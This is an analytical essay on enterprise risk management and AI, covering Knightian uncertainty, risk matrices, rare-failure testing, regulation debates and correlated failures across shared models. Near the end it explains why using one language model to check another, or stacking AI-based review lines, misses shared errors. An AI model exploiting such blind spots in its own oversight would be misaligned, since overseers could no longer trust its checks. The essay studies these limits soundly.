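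This view fits surprises that are faults. If an update makes the insurer's model add invented injuries to its summaries, the vendor can correct it, and a good contract can require the vendor to do so. The hacking ability in the Zero Energy test was not a fault, and OpenAI has not tried to remove it because the same skill helps defenders find and repair weaknesses. According to Thesis9, the company released the model with tighter safeguards and offers a more permissive version to approved security specialists. Developers also set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and crossing one triggers such precautions. A business that never bought the model has no say in these decisions, even though an attacker may one day use a similar model against it.

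## Dangers that cannot be listed or given a probability

The company that reviewed its register once a year had at least thought of an AI break-in, but it had no record of past break-ins from which to work out a likelihood score. The economist Frank Knight described this difficulty a century ago while trying to explain why businesses make profits.

### Knight's distinction

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, separates three kinds of probability judgement. The first is a calculation, such as working out the chance of rolling a six from the shape of the die. The second is based on counting cases, as when an insurer works out the chance that a building will burn down by counting the fires among thousands of similar buildings. The third is an estimate, which people make when there are no similar cases to count. Knight's example is a manufacturer considering enlarging a factory.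 The manufacturer will have an opinion about how the expansion will turn out, but too few comparable expansions exist to show how often such opinions are wrong.

Knight reserves the word "risk" for chances people can measure and calls the rest "uncertainty". Risk in this sense hardly troubles a business. Champagne makers know roughly what share of bottles will burst, so they treat breakage as a cost and charge customers for it. Building owners get the same result by buying insurance. Nobody can turn uncertainty into a fixed cost this way.

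In Knight's account, people constantly put numbers on uncertain events and also judge how far to trust those numbers. The line between risk and uncertainty is not sharp, since cases range by degrees from fire insurance to nearly unique decisions. Many economists have gone further and treated all uncertainty as a kind of risk. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* argues instead that the distinction is real, and names AI as one area where it may matter.

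An estimate still requires somebody to have thought of the event. Knight mentions unforeseen events almost in passing, describing them as "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgement. People now call these unknown unknowns.

A made-up online retailer's risk register would treat the three cases like this:

| What the retailer knows | Example | What the register contains |
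|---|---|---|
| The hazard and its rate | Thieves use stolen cards for 2 in every 1,000 orders | A score based on records, which next year's losses will test |
| The hazard but not its rate | An attacker uses an AI agent to destroy the order records and their back-ups | A score based on opinion |
| Neither | Nobody can give one in advance | Nothing |

The first two scores look the same on the page. The missing row does more damage, because a danger without a row adds nothing to the total, as if someone had examined it and found it harmless. The retailer could add a row for "unforeseen events", but the person responsible for that row would have nothing specific to control.

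*Enhancing public sector enterprise risk management through interactive information processing* (Andersen and Young, 2023) describes the same tendency in US federal agencies. Andersen and Young argue that ERM draws officials' attention to events they can identify and measure, and away from those they cannot. This is a particular problem for governments, which often end up paying for disasters that private organisations did not prepare for.

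### Two losses with the same average

Risk managers often compare dangers by expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. Suppose that each year a company has a 50% chance of losing $200,000 to fraud and a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $1 billion in a disaster. Both risks have an expected loss of $100,000 a year.

Frauds and disasters have little in common for planning purposes. Over ten years the company will probably suffer about five frauds and lose about $1 million, so it can budget for them. It will almost certainly suffer no disaster in those ten years, but if it has only $300 million of capital, a single one will destroy it. The average loss is useful only if the company survives long enough for its losses to average out. Knight made an exception for this case, writing that a sensible person would treat a decision as standing alone when "one's whole fortune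 (or his life)" depended on it.

The calculation also assumes that the company knows the 1 in 10,000. If the true figure could be anywhere between one in a million and one in a hundred, the results are:

| Yearly probability | Expected loss from a $1 billion disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $10 million |

The company should spend millions on prevention if the top of the range is right, but barely discuss the risk if the bottom is right. When a risk register has room for only one score, whoever fills it in has to choose one, and the board sees that score without the range. ERM allows companies to record the range, and a company that did so would at least know which of its scores could be wrong by a factor of 10,000.

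### Cox's results

Most registers avoid such figures by using bands such as "rare" or "severe". Combining the two bands gives a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and impact on the other, often coloured green, yellow and red. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined the mathematics of these grids and found four limitations:

- A typical matrix can correctly and clearly rank only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%, since very different risks share a cell.
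- It can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.
- Its categories cannot show where money for controls would do the most good.
- The bands require judgement, so two people may rate the same risk in opposite ways.

The second result is the most surprising. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain it with Cox's simplest example, a grid of four cells. Put likelihood and impact on scales from 0 to 1 and call anything above 0.5 "high". A risk that is low on both is "low", and a risk that is high on only one is "medium". Now suppose that worse events are rarer, so that likelihood and impact always add up to, say, 0.75:

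| Likelihood | Impact | Rating | Likelihood × impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.35 | 0.40 | Low | 0.140 |
| 0.15 | 0.60 | Medium | 0.090 |

Every "medium" risk on this line is smaller than every "low" one. A medium risk has one value above 0.5 and the other below 0.25, so their product is below 0.125, while the product for a low risk is at least 0.125. The matrix therefore ranks all of these pairs wrongly, whereas tossing a coin would rank half of them correctly, which is why Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. It is common for the worst accidents to be rare, because organisations work hardest to prevent them.

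Better colouring cannot remove the problem, because risks with the same product of likelihood and impact lie along a curve, and the cells have straight edges. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) sets out three modest rules that Cox proposed. Every red risk should be larger than every green one. A risk whose likelihood and impact both grow should not jump straight from green to red. Equal risks should have the same colour, at least at the extremes. Cox proved from these rules that every cell in the lowest band of likelihood must be green, whatever its impact.

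The company scored the AI break-in at 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, which puts it in that band. A matrix that follows the rules would therefore colour it green, like the trivial risks.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested the theory on 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood. The more serious infections were indeed rarer, and the "low" category alone contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. But the researchers found no wrong ranking between categories among the real infections. They found one only after they filled a gap in the data with four invented points. They would keep the matrix to start a discussion, provided that it is not used to make the decision.

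That judgment is fair for blood infections, where someone had counted the cases. Some of Cox's followers recommend scales on which each band is ten times the last, which would separate the $200,000 fraud from the $1 billion disaster. But a probability between one in a million and one in a hundred would still span four bands. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes that people praise matrices as "the weapon of choice" when they have little or no data, but nobody can check the result under those conditions.

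### Tests that find nothing

Companies can run far more tests on AI systems than on building fires, so testing might turn uncertainty into measurable risk. The bank that found no serious error in 500 draft letters could use this result to put an upper limit on the likely error rate. If a system's true failure rate is *p*, its chance of passing 3,000 independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so that is the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence.

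A rate of 0.1% still allows 1,000 failures in a million uses. To show with the same confidence that the system fails less than once in a million uses, the company would need about three million tests without a failure. As with the letters, the tests must also resemble real use, and an attacker looks for requests that make the system fail rather than choosing them at random.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use small tests to forecast how a model will behave across many more requests. They estimate how likely each request is to produce a bad behaviour, rather than recording only whether it does. The highest of these probabilities grows predictably as the number of requests rises, so a few thousand tests can support a forecast for up to a thousand times as many. One of their examples is help with making dangerous chemicals. The method improves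 the estimate only for a hazard that the tester has already named.

Statisticians can partly estimate the probability of hazards that nobody has named. Their method comes from the question of how likely the next animal is to belong to a species that nobody has yet seen. The usual estimate is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of animals seen. If 3,000 tests of an AI system reveal several kinds of failure, and six of those kinds occur only once, the chance that the next test reveals a new kind is about 6/3,000, or 0.2%. In a million uses, the company should then expect about 2,000 failures of kinds that did not appear in testing.

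*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a rule for when to stop testing. A developer who keeps checking an ordinary estimate may stop at a lucky moment and release the system too early. The paper's upper limit remains valid however often the developer checks it, so testing can end as soon as the limit falls below a chosen threshold. On records of real coding agents, the method gave tighter limits than simpler methods did.

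So unknown dangers can sometimes be measured, which is a real gain for risk managers. The guarantee depends on a stable pattern of use, although Li and colleagues can correct for some known differences between the tests and real use. Somebody must also be able to recognise a failure on seeing it. The limit applies to how often new failures occur, not to how much harm they do, so a 0.2% chance of a new kind of spelling mistake counts the same as a 0.2% chance of a new way to delete a hospital's records.

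### What banks measured before 2008

Banks had already faced this problem, with far better data than most users of AI will ever have. From the 1990s, their main measure of trading risk was value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio is expected not to exceed on a given share of days. If a bank's one-day value-at-risk at the 99% level is $50 million, it expects to lose more than that on only two or three of the year's 250 trading days. Regulators accepted the measure for calculating how much capital banks needed to cover trading losses.

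Value-at-risk does not measure how large the losses are on those two or three days. Suppose a trader sells insurance that costs the bank $2 billion if some event happens, which has a 1 in 200 chance on any day. On 99.5% of days the trader collects a premium and loses nothing, so the position's value-at-risk at the 99% level is zero. Banks also calculated the measure from past prices, often from only a few calm years, and usually assumed that they could sell their holdings within days.

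The Swiss bank UBS held large amounts of top-rated mortgage securities. According to its 2008 report to shareholders, it protected some of them against only the first few per cent of losses, because it judged from past prices that this was enough, and then treated them as fully hedged. It lost billions on them. In August 2007 Goldman Sachs's finance chief, David Viniar, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If market movements followed the familiar bell curve, a fall of even seven standard deviations would occur about once in three billion years of trading, so the sensible conclusion was that they did not follow it.

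Official reviews of the crisis examined how people managed risk as well as the mathematics they used. The Senior Supervisors Group, made up of bank supervisors from several countries, reported in 2008 that some firms had spotted the danger in mortgages as early as mid-2006 and shared the information across the business, and that these firms generally came through the early part of the crisis better. In 2009 the group criticised arrangements that gave risk-takers more status and influence than the independent risk managers who were supposed to restrain them. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission wrote in 2011 that too often "risk management became risk justification", and concluded that failures of governance and risk management at many large institutions were a key cause of the crisis.

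Stress tests, in which a bank estimates its losses in an imagined crisis, had not helped much either. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, found that before the financial crisis even "severe" scenarios typically produced losses of no more than three months' earnings. In Britain, the Turner Review of 2009 asked whether banks had been dealing with Knight's uncertainty all along rather than a risk that mathematics could model.

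The supervisors' evidence suggests that the crisis was foreseeable, although it is often cited as an event that nobody could have foreseen. A fall in American house prices was a known hazard, though its frequency was unknown, and some banks acted on it. Others were reassured by a precise number, and their risk managers had too little influence to dispute it. The Basel Committee has since replaced value-at-risk in its trading standard with the average loss on the worst days. This solves the problem in the insurance example, provided that the event appears in the data.

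### Kolt and Howell on AI rules

Two critics argue that lawmakers are repeating the mistake with AI. In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), the legal scholar Noam Kolt borrows a term from the essayist Nassim Taleb, who calls an event a black swan if it is unexpected, has an extreme impact and seems explicable afterwards. Kolt finds that NIST's framework and the then-proposed EU AI Act deal poorly with general-purpose systems, with the spread of AI to people who would misuse it, and with damage to institutions such as elections. He writes that NIST's framework "pays lip service" to harm to society without explaining how to tackle it.

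Kolt wants regulators to prepare for disasters they cannot predict. Kolt recommends that they collect current information on what AI systems can do, and use several kinds of rules so that if one fails, the others still work. They should also try out new rules and measure the results, and choose methods that will still work when there are many more AI systems to supervise. When comparing costs and benefits, they should give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Tokson (2024) likewise argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that policymakers should address AI's future risks now, even though those risks are hard to quantify.

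The final EU AI Act partly addressed Kolt's concern by adding duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, objects that this turned the uncertainty into a flexible legal category, whose meaning is itself uncertain, without resolving it.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (Howell, 2024) starts from Knight's distinction and reaches nearly the opposite policy. The report comes from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that favours free markets. Howell accepts that risk management suits older software, which engineers designed to be precise. But generative AI's outputs vary endlessly, and it enters human systems that nobody fully understands, so Howell argues that no procedure can prevent harms that nobody can foresee.

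AEI's *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024) argues that to manage a harm, a company must be able to define it, detect it and design something that prevents or reduces it. With language models, companies cannot do even the first of these, because the developers themselves do not know why a model produces a particular output. The procedures of ISO, NIST and the EU therefore address, at best, harms that people have already experienced or can anticipate.

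Howell concludes that some harm is inevitable while society learns, and recommends rules for particular uses of AI rather than for AI in general, ways to compensate people who are harmed, and insurance. Kolt would spend more on preventing the worst outcomes, and points out that money cannot undo some of them.

Insurance is the weak point in Howell's proposal. In Knight's account, insurance works because insurers can group and count similar cases, and uncertainty begins where they cannot. Insurers do sometimes cover unusual events on judgement alone, at a high price and with a low limit. But CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers pulling back from AI so far that they have become an "accidental brake" on its use, which is something Howell wanted to avoid.

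For cases where nobody can assign probabilities, Kolt considers the maximin rule, under which regulators choose the policy with the least bad worst case. Suppose that releasing a system brings either $10 billion in benefits or a $500 billion catastrophe, and that banning it brings neither. The difficulty is that maximin forbids the release even if the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion. A regulator who compares expected values would allow it at any probability below about 2% (10/510). This regulator could therefore approve the release even if experts agreed only that the probability was between one in a million and one in a hundred. If the probability could be as high as 10%, the range would no longer settle the decision.

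Regulators can therefore sometimes decide without a precise probability and without maximin. However, comparing averages fails for a loss from which society could not recover, just as it failed for the company with $300 million. Kolt also rejects the stricter view that safety should override everything else, because a ban can do harm too. Howell accepts that intervention is justified once "waiting and learning" is no longer prudent. Kolt and Howell disagree mostly about when that point comes, and Knight's distinction cannot settle it.

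### Methods that need no probability

A defender of risk management can answer that the profession has never relied only on scores. It has other methods, most of which work without a probability:

| Method | Does it need a probability? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario exercise: managers rehearse an imagined crisis | No | Managers' time |
| Reverse stress test: they start from the company's collapse and look for causes | No | Managers' time, and an uncomfortable discussion |
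| Reserve of money, stock or staff | No, if the company chooses the loss it wants to survive | Resources that sit idle |
| Expert elicitation: specialists give estimates under a set procedure | It produces one | Fees, and the danger of trusting the result too much |
| Precautionary limit on what a system may do | No | Lost benefits and lost experience |

Scenario exercises take little staff time. A two-day exercise for ten managers uses 20 working days. They may discover that nobody knows who can switch off the ordering system, which is worth knowing whatever the odds of an attack. The banks' experience shows that the exercise goes wrong when the people who choose the scenario also have to deal with the consequences of the result, because they choose a mild scenario.

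A reverse stress test makes that harder because it starts from collapse. British regulators began requiring banks to run such tests after the crisis. The retailer might ask what could stop it taking orders for a month, and find that an AI attack, a fire and a supplier's bankruptcy all could. It can learn that its cash would run out in three weeks without listing every cause. But it still has to imagine the right kind of collapse, and the review of open problems in frontier AI found the same limit in other methods that work backwards from a harm.

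Reserves protect against causes nobody has named, since money and spare copies are useful after almost any disaster. But they can be very expensive. The company with $300 million of capital would need another $700 million to survive the $1 billion loss. If capital costs 8% a year, the extra capital would cost $56 million a year, while the expected loss is $10 million at the top of its range. The company's shareholders would rather take the chance, because they can lose only what they invested. Creditors, customers or taxpayers would bear much of the remaining loss.

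Smaller reserves are easier to justify. An offline copy of the order records might cost the retailer $200,000 a year and would help after an attack, a fire or an employee's mistake. Outside help is less dependable because other companies may need the same engineers at the same time.

Expert elicitation is the only method here that tries to supply the missing probability. If three experts put the yearly chance of the $1 billion disaster at one in a million, one in 10,000 and one in a hundred, the middle answer gives an expected loss of $100,000, while the average gives about $3.4 million. Neither figure is more scientific, so the board should see all three answers. AI developers who set numerical limits on catastrophic risk depend on such estimates.

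Attackers make the estimates worse. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that methods designed for machinery do not generally work for terrorism, because terrorists, unlike machines, gather information and compare their options before they act. Someone who uses AI to break into companies also looks for the least protected part, and if a company's defences follow its experts' estimates, that person may attack where the estimates were low.

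A company can set precautionary limits without predicting what an attacker will do. If a separate system stops the retailer's AI agent from paying out more than $50,000 a day, the retailer cannot lose more than that a day through the agent's payments, whether the cause is an attack, a faulty update or something nobody has identified. Honest customers sometimes wait for a refund as a result, but the retailer can see these delays and adjust the limit, which makes the limit one of the better trade-offs in the table. It does not reduce harm that the agent could do without paying anyone.

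The harm from restricting a whole technology is harder to see. AEI recalls the red flag laws, which had a man with a flag control how early road locomotives travelled. People learned to expect slow vehicles, and when lawmakers repealed the rules, many did not get out of the way in time. AEI concludes that the laws caused more injuries by preventing people from learning. The example is a good argument for relaxing a limit in stages, but a weaker one against having a limit at all, because enough people survive a road accident to learn from it, and that might not be true of an AI disaster.

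## Failures that strike many companies at once

Suppose ten companies each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure every year. If they run different systems that fail independently, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If they all use the same model, and the only danger is a flaw in that model, the chance is 1%.

| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
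| Average number of failures a year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one company fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that three or more fail | 0.01% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 10⁻²⁰ | 1% |

In both cases, each company's risk register would contain the same row, with the same 1% likelihood, and the companies' expected losses would add up to the same total. Even if only one-tenth of each company's risk comes from a model they all use, and the rest comes from its own systems, the chance that all ten fail together is still about 0.1%.

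A joint failure also hurts each company more than failing alone would, because many controls depend on other companies still working. A manufacturer with a second supplier scores its residual risk of late deliveries as low. If both suppliers plan production with the same model, a fault in the model may stop both on the same day, so the manufacturer's score is too low.

### Why the method stops at the company's edge

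Under both enterprise risk management (ERM) and SR 26-2, managers combine risks only within their own organisation. After the 2008 crisis, Power (2009) argued in *The risk management of nothing* that the security ERM provides is limited at best and illusory at worst, partly because it deals poorly with connections between organisations.

Eight to Late's *The illusion of enterprise risk management*, a review of Power's essay, explains that ERM's supporters want companies to "embed" risk management, for example by writing it into job descriptions and making senior managers responsible for it. Power objected that this embeds risk management in one organisation at a time, and that ERM "cannot represent embeddedness in the sense of interconnectedness".

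Power saw a better example in business continuity management, the planning that keeps an organisation running through a disaster. It brings together specialists from different fields and relies on collective action. These planners might well ask which suppliers use the same AI model. But they too work for one company and cannot make its competitors reveal what software they use. Part of the problem is therefore missing information, which a company cannot get by redesigning its internal method.

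### When everyone adopts the better algorithm

Researchers call the reliance of many decision-makers on one algorithm "monoculture", after fields planted with a single crop that one disease can destroy. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that this reliance can make decisions worse even in normal years, whereas the crop comparison suggests that everyone gets better decisions in normal years in exchange for a small chance of disaster.

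In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. The firms would agree on who is best if they could observe the candidates' quality, but they have only imperfect rankings. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives the same ranking to both firms if both use it. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

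In a simplified example with made-up figures, only one of three applicants is good. A human evaluator puts that applicant first half the time and otherwise ranks all three at random. The algorithm puts that applicant first 70% of the time and otherwise also ranks at random.

| Choice of the two firms | Each firm's chance of hiring the good applicant |
|---|---|
| Both use their own evaluators | 45.8% |
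| One uses the algorithm, the other its evaluator | 54.2% with the algorithm, 40.8% with the evaluator |
| Both use the algorithm | 45.0% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its competitor does, so both adopt it and end up slightly worse off than if neither had. When the algorithm misjudges the applicants, the firm that hires second has to pick from the same faulty list, whereas its own evaluator would have judged them independently. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee with two posts to fill, which may do better to make one appointment and meet again the next day to re-rank the remaining candidates.

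Their theorem has two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must on average be better than the second on that list. Second, the firm that hires second must do better if its competitor used a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then however accurate the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will rationally adopt, even though they would make better hires in total with their own evaluators.

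The theorem guarantees only that such an algorithm exists. In the made-up case, the two firms gain from sharing the algorithm once it gets the ranking right more than 75% of the time.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that, in a more general model with any number of firms and sources of advice, the best possible total is at most twice what the firms achieve when each chooses for itself. (This Kleinberg is Robert, while Raghavan's co-author is Jon.) The gap is much smaller in the made-up case. The best arrangement there is for one firm to use the algorithm and the other its evaluator, and one of them then hires the good applicant 95% of the time instead of 90%.

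The proof starts with the people firms would hire under the best arrangement. If firms acting selfishly hire at least half of these people, measured by value, they lose at most half of the best possible value. Otherwise, many of these people are still available, and firms could have hired them by switching to other advice. Since no firm wants to switch, its current hire must be worth at least as much on average. The bound holds only if the sources of advice tend to rank any two candidates correctly. If the sources are badly biased, the loss has no limit.

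The paper calls this answer "rather reassuring", and it is reassuring about the average quality of hiring. It is less reassuring about the ten companies in the first table, whose average result is the same in both columns.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Companies could avoid a shared flaw by buying different models, if those models fail on different things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using more than 350 models. It measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

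On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers to each question would have produced a match a third of the time. On a leaderboard of 349 models run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no announced connection between the two models.

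Models from the same company, with the same architecture or of similar size had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for those features. Companies that each pick the best available model will therefore tend to pick models that fail alike, which weakens the hope that competition will produce variety.

Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring, using 20 models and real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all firms used the same model, 75% would get none, since every firm would interview the same people. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable.

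A second simulation, in which 30 firms filled one post each from 60 applicants, produced more mixed results. Firms hired fewer of the best applicants when they all used the same model, as the theory predicts. But they did best with the newest models from different developers, even though these make more similar errors than randomly selected models, so accuracy mattered more than variety. Applicants who got a job liked it better when firms used the same model, because a few applicants received many offers and could choose. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job if firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely if they shared a model.

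### How many judges are there really?

Correlation between errors can be converted into an effective number of independent judges. Suppose *N* judges make errors of the same variance σ², and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is σ²(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)/*N*. For *n* independent judges it would be σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

*n* = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

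In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured ρ, the correlation between forecasters, for four small open models. Copies of the same model had an average ρ of about 0.68, so ten copies count as about 1.4 independent forecasters. Between different models ρ was 0.40, so ten count as 2.2. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the number of independent forecasters they count as can never exceed 1/ρ. In a simulated betting market, ten copies of one model were right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy working alone.

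The researchers traced much of the similarity to preference optimisation, a training stage that teaches a model to favour the kinds of answers people prefer. In one model, this stage raised ρ from 0.56 to 0.80. The questions came from a test built around common misconceptions, so they may exaggerate the overlap.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared larger models from three developers (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro), all of which are now old. Their errors on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three together were worth about 1.2 independent models. Spiro puts the usual correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3.

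Part of that 0.77 comes from how Spiro defined an error, as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if neither knew anything about the questions. The human range comes from other research, which may have measured errors differently. Spiro also looked for signs that people on the forecasting site Metaculus had begun to copy the models' mistakes and found no clear evidence, but the sample was too small to rule it out.

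### A hard exam or a shared blind spot

The same problem affects most of this research. Suppose two unrelated models each answer the easy half of a test correctly 95% of the time and the hard half 45% of the time. Both will be wrong on about 15% of the questions, because they tend to get the same hard questions wrong. That is more than the 9% one would calculate from their overall scores of 70% by multiplying 0.3 by 0.3.

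*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the leaderboard data using a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability together. Much of the apparent correlation then disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. Garg also co-wrote the study by Kim and colleagues, and Raghavan co-wrote the original theorem, so this criticism comes from within the field.

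Jo and colleagues do not conclude that monoculture is a myth. Their method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers, so a blind spot shared by all the models looks the same as a hard question. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation between those models seemed to vanish, but it returned as they added other companies' models for comparison. They also proved that a flexible enough account of difficulty and ability can explain away any amount of agreement. They could not settle whether there was monoculture in the Helm data. In the Hugging Face data some monoculture remained, because the models fell into groups that matched their developers more closely than their strengths.

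Other results also lie between the extremes. Gorecki and Hardt, in *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025), tested 50 models and found real similarity, though rewording the prompt produced some variety. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), had found that sharing training data makes outcomes more alike, while the effect of sharing a foundation model, a general model that others adapt, was less clear. Burtch, in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), argues that similar wording need not mean similar ideas. In entries to programming contests, Burtch found more and more people starting their random number generators from 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Language models seem to have reinforced this habit, which is harmless, but a security flaw could spread in the same way.

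### Checking one model with another

The reason two models agree matters little to a company that uses one to check the other. If both misread a difficult invoice in the same way, the check will miss the mistake.

COSO's 2026 guidance on generative AI recommends that companies compare outputs "across independent models" to detect inconsistency, bias or drift, and lists this technique among the leading ways to make AI controls reliable. It does not explain how a company would establish that two models are independent.

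Suppose a company has 10,000 documents to sort into four categories, and each of two models gets 5% of them wrong. An employee looks at every document on which the models disagree. If the errors are independent, both models are wrong on 25 documents and choose the same wrong category for about 8. The employee never sees those 8, so the check catches about 492 of the first model's 500 errors. Now suppose the errors have a correlation of 0.4, as Begin and colleagues found between different models, and that two wrong models choose the same category 60% of the time, as they do on Helm. Both are then wrong on 215 documents and agree on 129 of those, so the check catches only 371 of the 500 errors.

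The two figures come from different experiments, so the result is only an illustration. It suggests that cross-checking is worth doing but leaves many more errors than a company would expect if it assumed the models' errors were independent. Kim and colleagues found a related problem when they used one model to grade others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

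The three lines model has the same weakness if all three lines use AI. A department might draft a report with a language model, the risk team review it with a second copy of the model, and the auditors test it with a third. With a correlation of 0.68, the three checks are worth only about 1.3 independent checks, though the organisation chart still shows three. The Gradient Institute (2026), an Australian research organisation, warns that agreement between AI agents can be "an artefact of shared vulnerability rather than correctness", and that people overseeing the agents may take it as proof that the system works.

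COSO also recommends human review, tests on cases with known answers, and comparison with software that follows fixed rules. These checks protect better against a shared error because they do not rely on a second language model.

### What one faulty update did

The clearest example of a failure at many companies at once is the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, which did not involve a language model. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could not restart on their own, and staff had to repair them one at a time. The insurance analytics firm Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the 500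 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses.

Buying the software, a leading product, had been sensible for each customer. Most risk registers would have listed it as a control against cyberattacks, but few would have mentioned that it could also stop the company and its competitors in the same hour.

AI developers also update models for many customers at once. A faulty model might give slightly wrong answers, and because it probably wouldn't crash computers, companies could act on those answers for weeks without noticing the errors.

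Financial authorities have worried about both kinds of failure. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the major economies, listed dependence on a few AI suppliers and increasingly similar market behaviour among the main ways AI could threaten financial stability. Its follow-up report in October 2025 found that authorities were at an early stage of monitoring these dangers and lacked data. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that a weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. In a 2024 survey by the Bank and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the top three model providers already accounted for 44% of all the providers that firms named.

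Insurers have the most direct reason to worry about shared failures. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim each year. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million a year and very rarely more than $20 million, so it can set a premium with confidence. If all the claims depend on the same AI model failing, the insurer usually pays nothing but has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion. The expected cost is the same in both cases, but a $1 billion loss could bankrupt the insurer.

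In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related liabilities. AIG said it had no plans to use them at that time. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could pay a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not 10,000 losses from one AI provider's mistake. Exclusions differ between policies, so a company that lists insurance as a control has to read the wording at every renewal. If the policy excludes AI, the company still bears a risk that its risk register lists as shared.

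### Who can see the total

No single party sees everything that matters:

| Who | What they can see | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| A company using AI | Its own contracts and fallback plans | What competitors use, or which model its suppliers rely on |
| A model developer | Its direct customers and how much they use the model | How badly each customer would suffer without it |
| An insurer | What its policyholders disclose | Companies with other insurers |
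| A financial supervisor | The firms it supervises | Hospitals, retailers and other sectors |

Supervisors come closest to seeing which firms depend on the same AI model, because they can demand information from competitors and compare the answers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and make it available to the authorities. In November 2025, the European authorities used these registers to designate 19 suppliers, including the largest cloud companies, as critical and subject to direct oversight. But ten banks may buy complaint-sorting software from ten vendors that all rent the same language model, and a list of contracts will show this only if it also records which model each product uses.

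Britain has had similar powers over critical suppliers since January 2025. A year later the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the government had not yet designated any suppliers, and urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests.

Such a test could reveal problems that no company can find by itself. Suppose a supervisor asks ten banks what they would do if their main AI supplier failed for a week, and all ten answer that they would switch to the same competitor. Each plan is reasonable by itself, but if the competitor can take on only three more customers of their size, seven of the plans will fail. The supervisor can discover this with one questionnaire and a call to the competitor.

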